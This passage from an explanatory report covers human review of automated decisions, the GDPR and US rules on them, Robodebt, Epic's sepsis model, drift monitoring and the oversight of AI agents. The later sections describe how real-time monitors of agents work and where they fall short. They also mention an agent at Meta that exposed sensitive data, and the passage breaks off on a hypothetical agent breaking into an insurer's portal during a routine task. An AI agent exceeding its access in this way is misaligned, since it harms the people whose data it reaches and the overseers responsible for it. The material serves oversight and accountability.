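Requiring two reviewers to agree before overriding the system makes review useful instead of harmful, because two people rarely make the same mistake by chance, but it leaves 300 of the original 400 errors uncorrected. Article 14 applies the opposite rule to biometric identification, where either person can block a match by declining to confirm it. This makes sense if wrongly detaining someone is much worse than missing a match.

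The calculation depends on the reviewers being independent. In Skitka's experiment with 144 students, pairs who monitored the same simulator made as many errors as people working alone. The pairs shared a screen and saw the same instructions from the aid, so the result is weak evidence about reviewers who work separately. Each reviewer can also leave the work to the other. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, they found that having two official overseers risked leaving neither clearly responsible.

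### Oversight without reviewing each case

Some decisions happen too fast for a reviewer to act, such as when a robotaxi brakes for a child. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguished real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight and compliance oversight. In systemic oversight, people study results in bulk and change the system. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. A platform that found its reviewers were adding errors could stop reviewing every lock and instead have them study a month of locks and adjust the threshold. It would still need a way to correct individual mistakes.

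Reviewers may also lose the skill that makes them useful. Gaube and colleagues cited an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies as evidence that working with AI can erode expertise. One precaution is to have reviewers regularly decide a random share of cases without seeing the software's answer. This keeps them in practice and shows where their decisions differ from the software's. If the deployer then finds out which decisions were right, it can estimate how often the reviewers and the software are each wrong.

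## Notice, explanation and appeal for affected people

Reviewers see only what is in the file, and the affected person often knows something it leaves out, for example that the restaurant cancelled the order or that the unpaid bill belongs to somebody else. To use that knowledge, that person has to find out that software made the decision, learn why, and reach someone who can change it. European data protection law has required companies to help with this since 2018, and several newer laws do so in different ways.

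### The test in Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, restricts automated decisions about people. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) set out when it applies in a case about credit scores. According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), three conditions must all hold:

1. There is a decision.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict something about a person, such as their health or reliability.
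3. The decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The regulation's preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention.

The court read the "right not to be subject to" such decisions in Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects. A company may automate such a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data on health or religion.

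In guidelines adopted in 2018, European regulators tried to stop companies from getting around the word "solely" by having an employee click "approve" on every case. The guidelines require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

Companies and regulators also disagree about when automation is "necessary" for a contract. A lender could nearly always have a person read the application, though it would take longer. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, and to let companies use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In March 2026 a draft compromise from the Council, where national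 governments negotiate, appeared to drop the change, as EDRi noted with approval in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

### When a score is the decision

Many consequential decisions involve two organisations, one that calculates a score and another that acts on it. A German woman, whom the court called OQ, failed to get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

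If SCHUFA was right that only the lender had made a decision, Article 22 did not apply to SCHUFA. OQ then could not have used the article to get an explanation from anyone, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU closed this gap by ruling that the score can itself be the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

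The ruling relies heavily on that finding (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Suppose one bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with a low score, while another looks into their circumstances and refuses 60. The same score is probably a decision at the first bank but may not be at the second. An applicant sees only their own refusal and can't work out the percentage, so a regulator or court would have to ask the bank for it.

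### What counts as an explanation

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Scholars long disagreed about what this meant. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR did not give people a right to an explanation of a particular decision, because that right appears only in the preamble, which is not binding.

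The court settled much of this dispute in a case about a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. An Austrian operator turned a customer down because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. Her score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. Giving her the algorithm would not be enough, because a formula is neither concise nor intelligible to most people. The court suggested telling her how far different data would have changed the result, which computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation.

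A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must show it to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. Companies therefore do not have to publish their models, but a person who wants to challenge a €10 contract may have to wait for a ruling.

### Uber's deactivated drivers

The largest penalty so far for automated decisions concerns drivers who lost access to their work. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection regulator on behalf of 171 Uber drivers, and in 2021 it added to the complaint. Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, so the Dutch regulator took over the investigation.

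Complaints from the same group of drivers had already led to two fines against Uber, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator: €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for sending personal data outside the EU. On 21 August 2026, the Dutch regulator announced a third fine, of €824,990,000, in its decision on automated deactivations.

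In a case covering incidents between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud. The grounds included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Low customer ratings also led to suspension and, if they persisted, to permanent deactivation. The Dutch regulator found that no person took part in these decisions and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them (EDPB, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Monique Verdier, the regulator's deputy chair, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being" (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*).

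Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final ruling by October 2026. It disputes both the findings and the size of the fine:

- Suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and nobody lost an account permanently on those grounds without human review.
- It never automated permanent deactivations at all. The regulator says that it did so for some drivers with low ratings.
- Few drivers were affected. In 2021 it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe because of low ratings.
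- The policies were historic and it "discontinued" them years ago, according to a statement in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026). It says drivers now get human review and can appeal.

The figure of 126 covers one of about five years and excludes everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud, so it is a poor measure of how many drivers lost income. The argument about brief suspensions is more serious because Article 22 requires a significant effect, so the length of the suspensions may matter on appeal. A ten-minute suspension would hardly qualify, but one lasting several days could leave a full-time driver unable to pay rent.

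Under Article 22, a right to appeal is a safeguard for decisions that already fall under an exception, so offering one afterwards would not by itself make an automated suspension lawful. An earlier ruling also counts against Uber's argument about human review. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in favour of several drivers whom Uber had deactivated over alleged fraud, and described the human involvement as not much more than symbolic.

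The regulator based the fine on Uber's 2025 turnover of about €44.5 billion. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, or about €1.78 billion in this case, so the fine was a little under half the maximum. None of this money goes to the drivers. Sterling reported that PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

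The EU has since made a stricter rule for platform work. A 2024 directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. A courier locked out by fraud software would no longer have to show that the lockout was significant.

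### Britain and California

Other governments have gone in the opposite direction and allow most automated decisions, provided that people can challenge them.

| Rules | What triggers them | What a person can demand |
|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | A decision with significant effects that rests solely on automated processing | No automated decision unless an exception applies; then human intervention, a chance to respond and a way to contest it |
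| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | A decision with significant effects and no meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest it |
| California, privacy regulations | Software that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement on finance, housing, education, work or healthcare | Notice before use, an explanation on request and, with exceptions, a way to opt out |

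The UK's new articles have been in force since February 2026. The old prohibition survives mainly for decisions that use sensitive data. For other decisions, a company no longer has to show that automation is necessary for a contract or that the person consented. If the Uber suspensions had happened under these rules, the main dispute would probably have been whether drivers had adequate information and a real chance to appeal, rather than whether software was allowed to suspend them.

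Britain also wrote the idea of meaningful human involvement into law. When judging whether involvement is meaningful, a company must consider how far it reached the decision through profiling. Ministers can add detail through regulations. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, says in its guidance on AI that reviewers must weigh and interpret the software's recommendation, consider other factors and have the authority to go against it.

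The government argued that the old rules discouraged useful automation because companies could not tell when an exception applied. The Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, opposed the change because it leaves people to challenge bad decisions after the harm is done. Both are right about the effect, since a general permission is easier to apply than a list of exceptions but protects people only as well as the appeals process does.

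California's regulations cover larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data. Covered companies that already use such software for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The regulations define human involvement more exactly than European law does. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If any of these requirements is not met, the software counts as having substantially replaced human judgement.

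A business doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. It also doesn't have to offer one for some hiring software that only assesses how well applicants would do the job, if the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. In that case, a rejected applicant could get an explanation but would have no right under these rules to human review of the application.

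An earlier draft would also have covered software that plays a key part in a human decision. Businesses complained about the cost, and Governor Gavin Newsom urged the state's privacy agency to narrow the rules. Consumer groups and trade unions objected that a company could now avoid the rules by saying a person had made the decision. The three-part definition limits this, but an outsider would need access to the company's records to check whether its reviewers meet it.

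In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have prohibited employers from dismissing or disciplining workers solely on the basis of an automated system's output. He considered its notice requirements too broad. SB 947 took up dismissals again. California's privacy regulations already treat dismissal as a significant decision, but they give the worker information and a way to object rather than prohibiting automated dismissals.

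### Colorado's presumption

All three sets of rules in the table depend on how much a human contributed to the decision, which the affected person cannot observe. Colorado's SB 26-189, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, addresses this by presuming that if a reviewer saw the software's score, it influenced the decision.

Suppose a loan officer reads an application, sees a score of 570 on the screen and refuses the loan. The applicant suspects the score was decisive, but the officer says it made no difference. Under a presumption, the applicant would not have to prove what the officer was thinking, only that the score was on the screen, which the lender's logs should record. The SCHUFA test would require evidence of how often low scores lead to refusal.

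A lender could avoid the presumption by having the officer decide before seeing the score, which would also make the officer's judgement more independent. But a lender could also make worse decisions by hiding useful information from its officers for legal reasons. Businesses can also object that the presumption applies even when everyone ignores the score. If they can rebut it, they will need records showing that reviewers regularly depart from the score, so the burden falls on the party that controls the records.

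The state's earlier AI law, passed in 2024, would have required deployers to give people the main reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 after companies objected to its cost and breadth.

### One refused applicant

A hypothetical case shows what these rights involve. Nadia, who lives in the EU, applies online for an €8,000 loan to buy a used car. The lender approves applicants who score at least 600 and automatically refuses everyone else. A credit agency starts each person at 700 points and makes deductions, which leave Nadia with 570.

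| Counted against Nadia | Points deducted | Her score without it |
|---|---|---|
| A missed payment | 60 | 630 |
| A recent change of address | 40 | 610 |
| Another recent loan application | 30 | 600 |

A lender that uses software to decide loan applications should say so on the application form. If it refuses an applicant, it should tell her again that software made the decision, name the credit agency it used and explain how to challenge the result. If the lender says only that it "cannot make an offer at this time", she may assume that she earns too little and give up.

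Removing any one of the three deductions would have got Nadia the loan. The lender could therefore truthfully write, "We would have approved your application if you had not recently moved", without telling her about the missed payment, which matters most because it belongs to another woman with a similar name. A counterfactual explanation is easy to understand, but it can conceal an error unless the company also lists the data it used. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, the company must disclose both the data and how it used them.

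Nadia asks the agency to remove the missed payment. Under the GDPR, the agency normally has a month to respond, and it must tell the lender about the correction unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A 2012 US Federal Trade Commission study of 1,001 Americans found that about one in five had an error on a credit report that an agency corrected after they disputed it. About one in twenty participants moved into a better risk category as a result.

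**Human reconsideration.** Nadia qualifies with a score of 630, so the lender can just run the software again. She would need a person to reconsider her application if the missed payment were really hers but had happened because her bank's systems failed that day, since the software has no field for this. The reviewer has to be able to read her bank's letter, take it into account and approve the loan, because confirming that 570 is less than 600 only repeats the software's check.

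EU consumer credit rules that began to apply on 20 November 2026 let borrowers ask for an explanation, give their own view and have the lender review its decision if its assessment involves automated processing. Because "involves" is much broader than "solely", Nadia does not have to prove that no person took part.

**Remedy.** The car may have gone to another buyer by now, but the lender can still approve the loan on the original terms. Nadia can also claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of the GDPR. She can complain to a regulator or go to court, but for most people only the company's own appeal process is fast enough to help. OQ complained to the regulator in October 2018, and the CJEU did not rule until December 2023, after which the case still had to go back to a German court.

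A good process would also include a search for other people with the same problem. If the agency confused two women with similar names, it has probably confused others, most of whom have not complained. A courier who wins back an account after two weeks has still lost two weeks' income, so when a decision takes away something a person already has, the deployer should consider letting them keep it until the appeal is over, unless there is an urgent risk.

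### How often people appeal

Few people appeal, even when they would have a good chance of winning. The health research organisation KFF found that when private Medicare insurers in the United States refused to approve treatment in advance in 2023, patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals. The insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals that were appealed. For insurance bought through the federal marketplace, people appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims in the same year, and insurers upheld 56% of the refusals that were appealed.

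These figures include decisions by people as well as software, and 81.7% is the share of appeals that succeeded, not the share of all refusals that were wrong. Out of every 1,000 refusals by Medicare insurers, patients appealed 117 and won about 96. If the other 883 cases had been equally strong, patients would have won about 721 more by appealing. But people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case or a doctor who will help, and some win because they send documents the insurer did not have the first time. The true number of additional wins is between zero and 721, and only a review of a random sample of the unchallenged refusals would narrow that range.

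A low number of appeals doesn't show that a deployer's decisions are good. Suppose a courier loses €80 because of a one-day account lock, and an appeal would take three hours and have a 50% chance of success. If the courier could earn €15 an hour in that time, the appeal would cost €45 in lost earnings for an expected gain of €40, so it makes sense to accept the lock even if it was a mistake. A platform could make thousands of such mistakes and receive hardly any appeals. Cutting the time to one hour would make an appeal worthwhile.

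### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the risk of making affected people prove that the software is wrong. From 2015 the government used it to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed only annual income. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported.

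Averaging annual income across fortnights works only for people with a steady income. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and received benefits for the other half. Her annual income was A$26,000, so the software treated her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. It counted A$1,000 a fortnight as undeclared income while she was on benefits, although she had correctly reported earning nothing.

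Before Robodebt, officials usually asked employers for payroll records when the figures didn't match. Robodebt made recipients find payslips or bank statements instead, often from years earlier. If they did not reply or could not find them, the government used their average income and demanded the money, often with a 10% recovery fee. This removed most of the work for officials and let the department increase its checks from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

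In 2021 the judge who approved a class action settlement found that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. That so many people paid shows that a lack of objections is weak evidence that decisions are correct. Some people no longer had the records, some trusted the government's arithmetic, and some had the money taken out of their tax refunds.

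People who appealed often won, but this did not stop the scheme. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge these rulings in a higher court, where a loss would have set a precedent. The tribunal did not publish them either, so people who later received letters could not find out that others had won on the same point. The scheme ended only after Deanna Amato, whose supposed debt was less than A$3,000, took her case to the Federal Court. The government conceded in November 2019 that her debt was unlawful.

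In July 2023, a royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that the law did not allow this kind of averaging. The commission also heard from the mothers of young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

The commission's 57 recommendations included a legal framework for automated government decisions. Agencies would tell people in plain language that they use automation and how it works, give them a clear way to seek a review, and let independent experts examine their rules and algorithms. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay the victims another A$475 million in compensation.

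## Monitoring, updates and incident reporting after deployment

Robodebt was flawed from its first day. Other systems pass fair tests but start making errors later, sometimes even though nobody has changed their code. Engineers call a gradual loss of accuracy "drift".

Suppose the delivery platform built its fraud software on data from city centres and then expands to the suburbs. Restaurants there are slow and far apart, so honest couriers cancel more often and the software locks more of them out. People also adapt to the software. Fraudsters who work out how many cancellations trigger a lock will stop one short of that number, and reviewers may stop checking the software's decisions after months of seeing it get them right. An update can cause similar problems suddenly. If a new version of the couriers' app records restaurants' cancellations as the courier's own, the fraud software will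 treat those cancellations as suspicious, even though its developer changed nothing.

Deployers have little agreed practice to follow when monitoring AI systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which drew on three workshops and 87 papers for NIST, found that methods and even vocabulary were still immature. Workshop participants complained that it was unclear what to measure and how to respond to anomalies.

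### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies patient record software to more than half of US hospitals, built a model that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. The model supports staff decisions rather than replacing them, but hundreds of hospitals used it to notice patients staff might miss.

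Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared its scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 |

The model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Of the patients it correctly flagged, 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late.

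A common summary of such results is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers measured 0.63.

Much of the difference came from how each side defined sepsis. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic relied on billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a clinical definition and ignored any score produced after a clinician acted. Epic's model also used antibiotics as an input, so its successful predictions could include cases of sepsis that a doctor was already treating. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*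 reported that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

The model may therefore have been just as weak on its first day, so it illustrates poor testing better than drift. Later, University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reported that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several conditions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that the model's AUC in external tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

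Epic released a second version in 2022. The first had used the same fixed weights everywhere, whereas hospitals can train the second on their own patients, and it uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems:

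| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second row assumes that each site sets its alert threshold to catch 60% of cases. For version 2, that threshold was a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or receive far too many alerts. The 60% also excludes patients who developed sepsis before the model could give a reliable score. In Michigan these were 30% of all sepsis cases, so the model would have given useful warning in only about 42% of all cases there.

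Version 2 was better at every site, but more than 100 organisations still used version 1 in August 2025, four years after the first study. By then, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2.

### A monitoring loop

Any of those hospitals could have compared alerts with diagnoses itself. For the platform's fraud software, a monitoring loop might go like this:

1. The software logs each decision: the time, the data it received, its version number, the score, the threshold and any later correction. Without version numbers, nobody can tell whether the trouble began with an update.
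2. The fraud team tracks a few measures, broken down by city and type of courier, because a good average can hide a bad suburb.
3. It compares them with limits that managers set before launch, when nobody yet had a bad result to explain away.
4. If a measure crosses its limit, the software defers cases to people, goes back to its previous version or stops.
5. The team tells those who need to know, and records the cause and the repair.

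The limits might look like this:

| Measure | Limit | Response | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts locked per day | Twice the usual number | Reviewers decide all flagged cases | Engineer on duty, head of operations |
| Honest couriers among 500 locks checked each month | 11 | Investigators check 500 more | Fraud team, software developer |
| Honest couriers among 500 locks checked each month | 17 | Automatic locking stops until someone finds the cause | Senior managers, couriers' representatives, couriers wrongly locked out |

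The platform had set a maximum of 10 honest couriers in 500 locks, or 2%. If the true rate is exactly 2%, chance alone will produce 11 or more in about 42% of months, so a platform that shut the software down at 11 would often do so when the true rate was still within the limit. The count would reach 17 in only about one month in 40. If the rate doubles to 4%, the count has a 78% chance of reaching 17 at the first monthly check.

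These measures only show whether the software still makes the right decisions. Rao and colleagues list five other things to monitor: whether the service is reliable, how people interact with it, its security, its legal compliance and its wider effects. Participants in their workshops also worried about Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people are under pressure to improve it. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on keeping the number of successful appeals low can do so by improving the software or by making it harder to appeal.

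To stop using a system, a deployer also needs a fallback. The hospitals in the 2026 sepsis study could not silently test the two models side by side before switching, because the hospitals depended on alerts for patient care. After the switch, they kept version 1 running in the background, which allowed the two versions to be compared on the same patients. A deployer can instead run the new version in the background before switching, letting it score real cases without acting on them until its results are known.

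### Outcomes that come late or never

The monthly check works because an investigator can establish fairly quickly whether a courier was honest. A lender has to wait to see whether borrowers repay. Suppose it approves 2,000 loans a month and counts a loan as bad if the borrower defaults within a year. If the software starts approving the wrong people in January, the lender won't have the first complete results until the following January, after it has approved 24,000 loans. It will never have repayment records for the applicants it refused.

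Deployers therefore watch things they can see at once, such as the mix of scores. Lenders often use the population stability index. With *e* as the share of cases in a score band at launch and *a* as the share now, they add up this quantity across all bands:

(*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* / *e*)

By a common rule of thumb, a population stability index below 0.1 means little change in the distribution of scores, and one above 0.25 means a large change. Suppose a platform's fraud software used to give 80% of couriers a low score, 15% a medium one and 5% a high one, and the shares are now 70%, 20% and 10%. The index is 0.06, which counts as little change, but if a high score locks an account, the share of couriers locked out has doubled. The index would also miss fraudsters who have learned to keep their scores low, because it measures only how often the software gives each score.

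Outcome data can be misleading even when they are available. If an alert prompts a doctor to order antibiotics and a blood culture, the patient then meets part of the clinical definition of sepsis, so the alert may look right when it was wrong. Wong and colleagues (2026) acknowledged that this could have inflated their results, though the rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals switched models, which makes a large effect less likely. A correct alert can also look like a false alarm if it leads to early treatment that prevents organ damage.

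### Updates approved in advance

The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the software. In medicine that changes an authorised device, and in the United States a significant change normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A maker might put up with a drifting model to avoid the cost. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA authority to approve a predetermined change control plan, which the maker submits along with the device. The agency's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

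- A description of each planned change, specific enough to test. It says whether the change will reach every device or only some sites, and whether it will happen automatically.
- A protocol for making the changes, which covers the data, the retraining method, the tests and their pass marks, and how the maker will release the update and inform users.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

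Suppose a company wants to retrain its retinal screening software to work with a second type of camera. Its protocol might require a test on 900 new patients, with at least 87% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If the retrained software passes, the company can release it without a new submission and keep the results in its own records. If sensitivity is only 85%, the plan does not permit the release. Lowering the pass mark or adding a second eye disease would fall outside the plan and normally need a new review.

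The plan makes it easier to fix foreseeable problems quickly, but the FDA is relying on the maker to run the tests honestly and to use data that still resemble the patients. At least one pass mark should stay fixed across updates, because if a protocol allowed each version to be half a percentage point less sensitive than the one before, ten updates could lower the software's sensitivity from 87% to 82%.

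### When AI agents need real-time detection

A change control plan depends on knowing roughly what the software will do. That is harder to predict for AI agents, which pursue a goal through many linked actions, such as searching records, sending messages and making payments, with little review in between. Small error rates compound over these actions, so an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only about a 60% chance of completing 50 steps without an error, if the errors are independent.

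*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that action tools, which let agents edit files, run code or move money, rose between November 2024 and February 2026 from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use. In March 2026 an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it, and a monthly check would not have helped.

The alternative is real-time failure detection, in which automated monitors follow an agent as it works and either stop it or call a person when something looks wrong. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* gives three factors for deciding how much of it an agent needs:

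| Factor | More detection | Less detection |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes: how bad a failure could be | Handles sensitive personal or financial data, affects health or safety, can alter critical systems | Schedules meetings, summarises documents |
| Reversibility: how easily someone can undo it | Makes payments, deletes data, sends messages | Works in a test environment |
| Affordances: what the agent's design allows | Chooses and combines its own tools, remembers earlier sessions, makes long plans | Uses fixed tools and workflows |

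Suppose the delivery platform uses an agent to settle couriers' complaints. It reads bank details, pays refunds, closes accounts and chooses its own tools, so it needs strong detection on all three counts. The Partnership recommends checks at several points, because no single check catches everything. Before the agent acts, one monitor could hold any refund above €200 for approval. While the agent works, a second could stop it from continuing if it opens the files of couriers not involved in the complaint. A third could review the agent's steps together and flag 30 small refunds to the same account that each seemed harmless alone.

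The framework gives examples but no weights, so a deployer must still decide how to handle an agent whose actions are serious but easy to undo. The deployer should also ask who can undo them. A platform can reopen a courier's account in a second, but the courier still loses the evening's earnings unless the platform pays compensation.

Monitoring takes staff time and computing power. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor catches 90 of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones. Staff would get about 10,000 alerts a day, only about one in 112 of them real. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend spending most on the riskiest agents and using cheap checks to decide which cases need expensive ones. Anthropic used cheap checks this way in the classifiers that screen its models' output, and cut the extra computing cost from 23% to about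 1%.

Some engineers would rather restrict what agents can do than monitor them. Restrictions are usually cheaper and take effect sooner, but they only prevent failures that someone predicted. Many companies seem to be growing more cautious. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 56% of surveyed organisations with autonomous agents let them change live software with only automated checks, or planned to within a year, down from 75% a month earlier. Opinion rarely moves that far in a month, so part of the drop may reflect differences in who answered.

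### Gaps in agents' records

A monitor can only work with what the agent's software records. In *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* (2026), Partnership on AI found that the frameworks companies use to build agents do not consistently produce the records that monitoring requires. *Traccia* (2026) adds that logs differ so much between frameworks that a company using several has trouble putting together a single account of what happened.

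*The CASE Framework* (2026) found that only 14% of the monitoring tools it examined covered interactions between AI agents even partly, compared with more than 80% for each of the other three kinds of monitoring. If the platform's complaints agent wrongly reports that a courier confessed to fraud, and a second agent then closes the account, each agent's log could look normal.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) describes a fuller record. It would start with the agent's objective, permissions, settings and applicable policies. As the agent worked, the record would add each action, tool, intermediate result and contact with an outside system, along with every human approval or override. An investigator could then find out whether the agent exceeded its permissions or somebody had given it too many.

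*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that a company can keep an exhaustive log that the affected person cannot see or understand, and that collects more data about workers and users than a dispute requires. A log helps a courier who has been locked out of their account only if someone with the authority to reopen the account is required to review the log.

### Guidance in Singapore and the United States

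Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for agents in January 2026. Under it, companies should limit an agent's access and autonomy before deployment, make particular people accountable for it, test and monitor it, and give users the information and training they need. In July, Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) followed with a companion report on managing the risks of agents. Its ten principles include giving an agent the least access it needs, making its identity traceable, keeping records that others can audit and being able to interrupt it.

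The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which works alongside NIST, launched the American initiative in February 2026 to develop voluntary standards and best practices. Its acting director, Austin Mayron, described the first steps in Digital Watch's *Agentic AI in Focus Opportunities Risks and Governance* (2026). The centre asked industry about security problems and planned sessions on barriers to adoption in healthcare, education and finance, while NIST sought comments on a paper about agents' identity.

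A bank about to deploy an agent can already use Singapore's framework as a checklist. The American approach may produce more detailed standards that companies are more willing to adopt, but its focus on barriers to adoption will probably miss the problems of people who lose money to an agent.

### The AI Incident Database

When monitoring fails to prevent harm, a public record of the incident can still warn others. The Partnership on AI launched the AI Incident Database in 2020, modelled partly on aviation, where investigators share lessons from crashes. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a separate non-profit, now runs it. Anyone can submit a published report of harm or near harm involving an AI system. Editors check each submission and group reports of the same event under one number. Developers can then look up how similar products have failed.

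The database is useful for learning what can go wrong, but it is a poor measure of how often. It depends heavily on news coverage, so a rise in entries may reflect more accidents, wider use of AI or more press interest. Wrongful account locks will mostly be missing because they seldom make the news. Rao and colleagues also found that each incident database uses its own criteria, which makes the counts hard to combine.

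Public reports are even less useful for explaining failures by agents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that they omit sensitive records such as the agent's reasoning and browser history, which may be the only evidence of why it acted. Usually only the company that ran the agent has these records, and it has little reason to publish them.

### Duties to report

Several laws require companies to report incidents to an authority, each for a particular kind of system:

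| Rules | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US road safety order | Serious crashes of automated vehicles | 5 days |
| US medical device rules | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
| California's SB 53, for developers of the most advanced models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
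| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Serious incidents, including some breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days, or less for deaths and damage to critical infrastructure |

Because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, the rule in the last row will have little effect before December 2027. None of the three American rules would apply if a system wrongly locked accounts for a month.

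The deadline for reporting an incident generally runs from when the company learns of it, so a company with poor monitoring may never have to report anything. A strict deadline also forces companies to report before they understand the cause, so many regimes accept a short first notice and a fuller report later.

### The cost of a late report

Suppose an AI company's agent breaks into a health insurer's data portal in June during a routine task, and the company does not tell the insurer until September.

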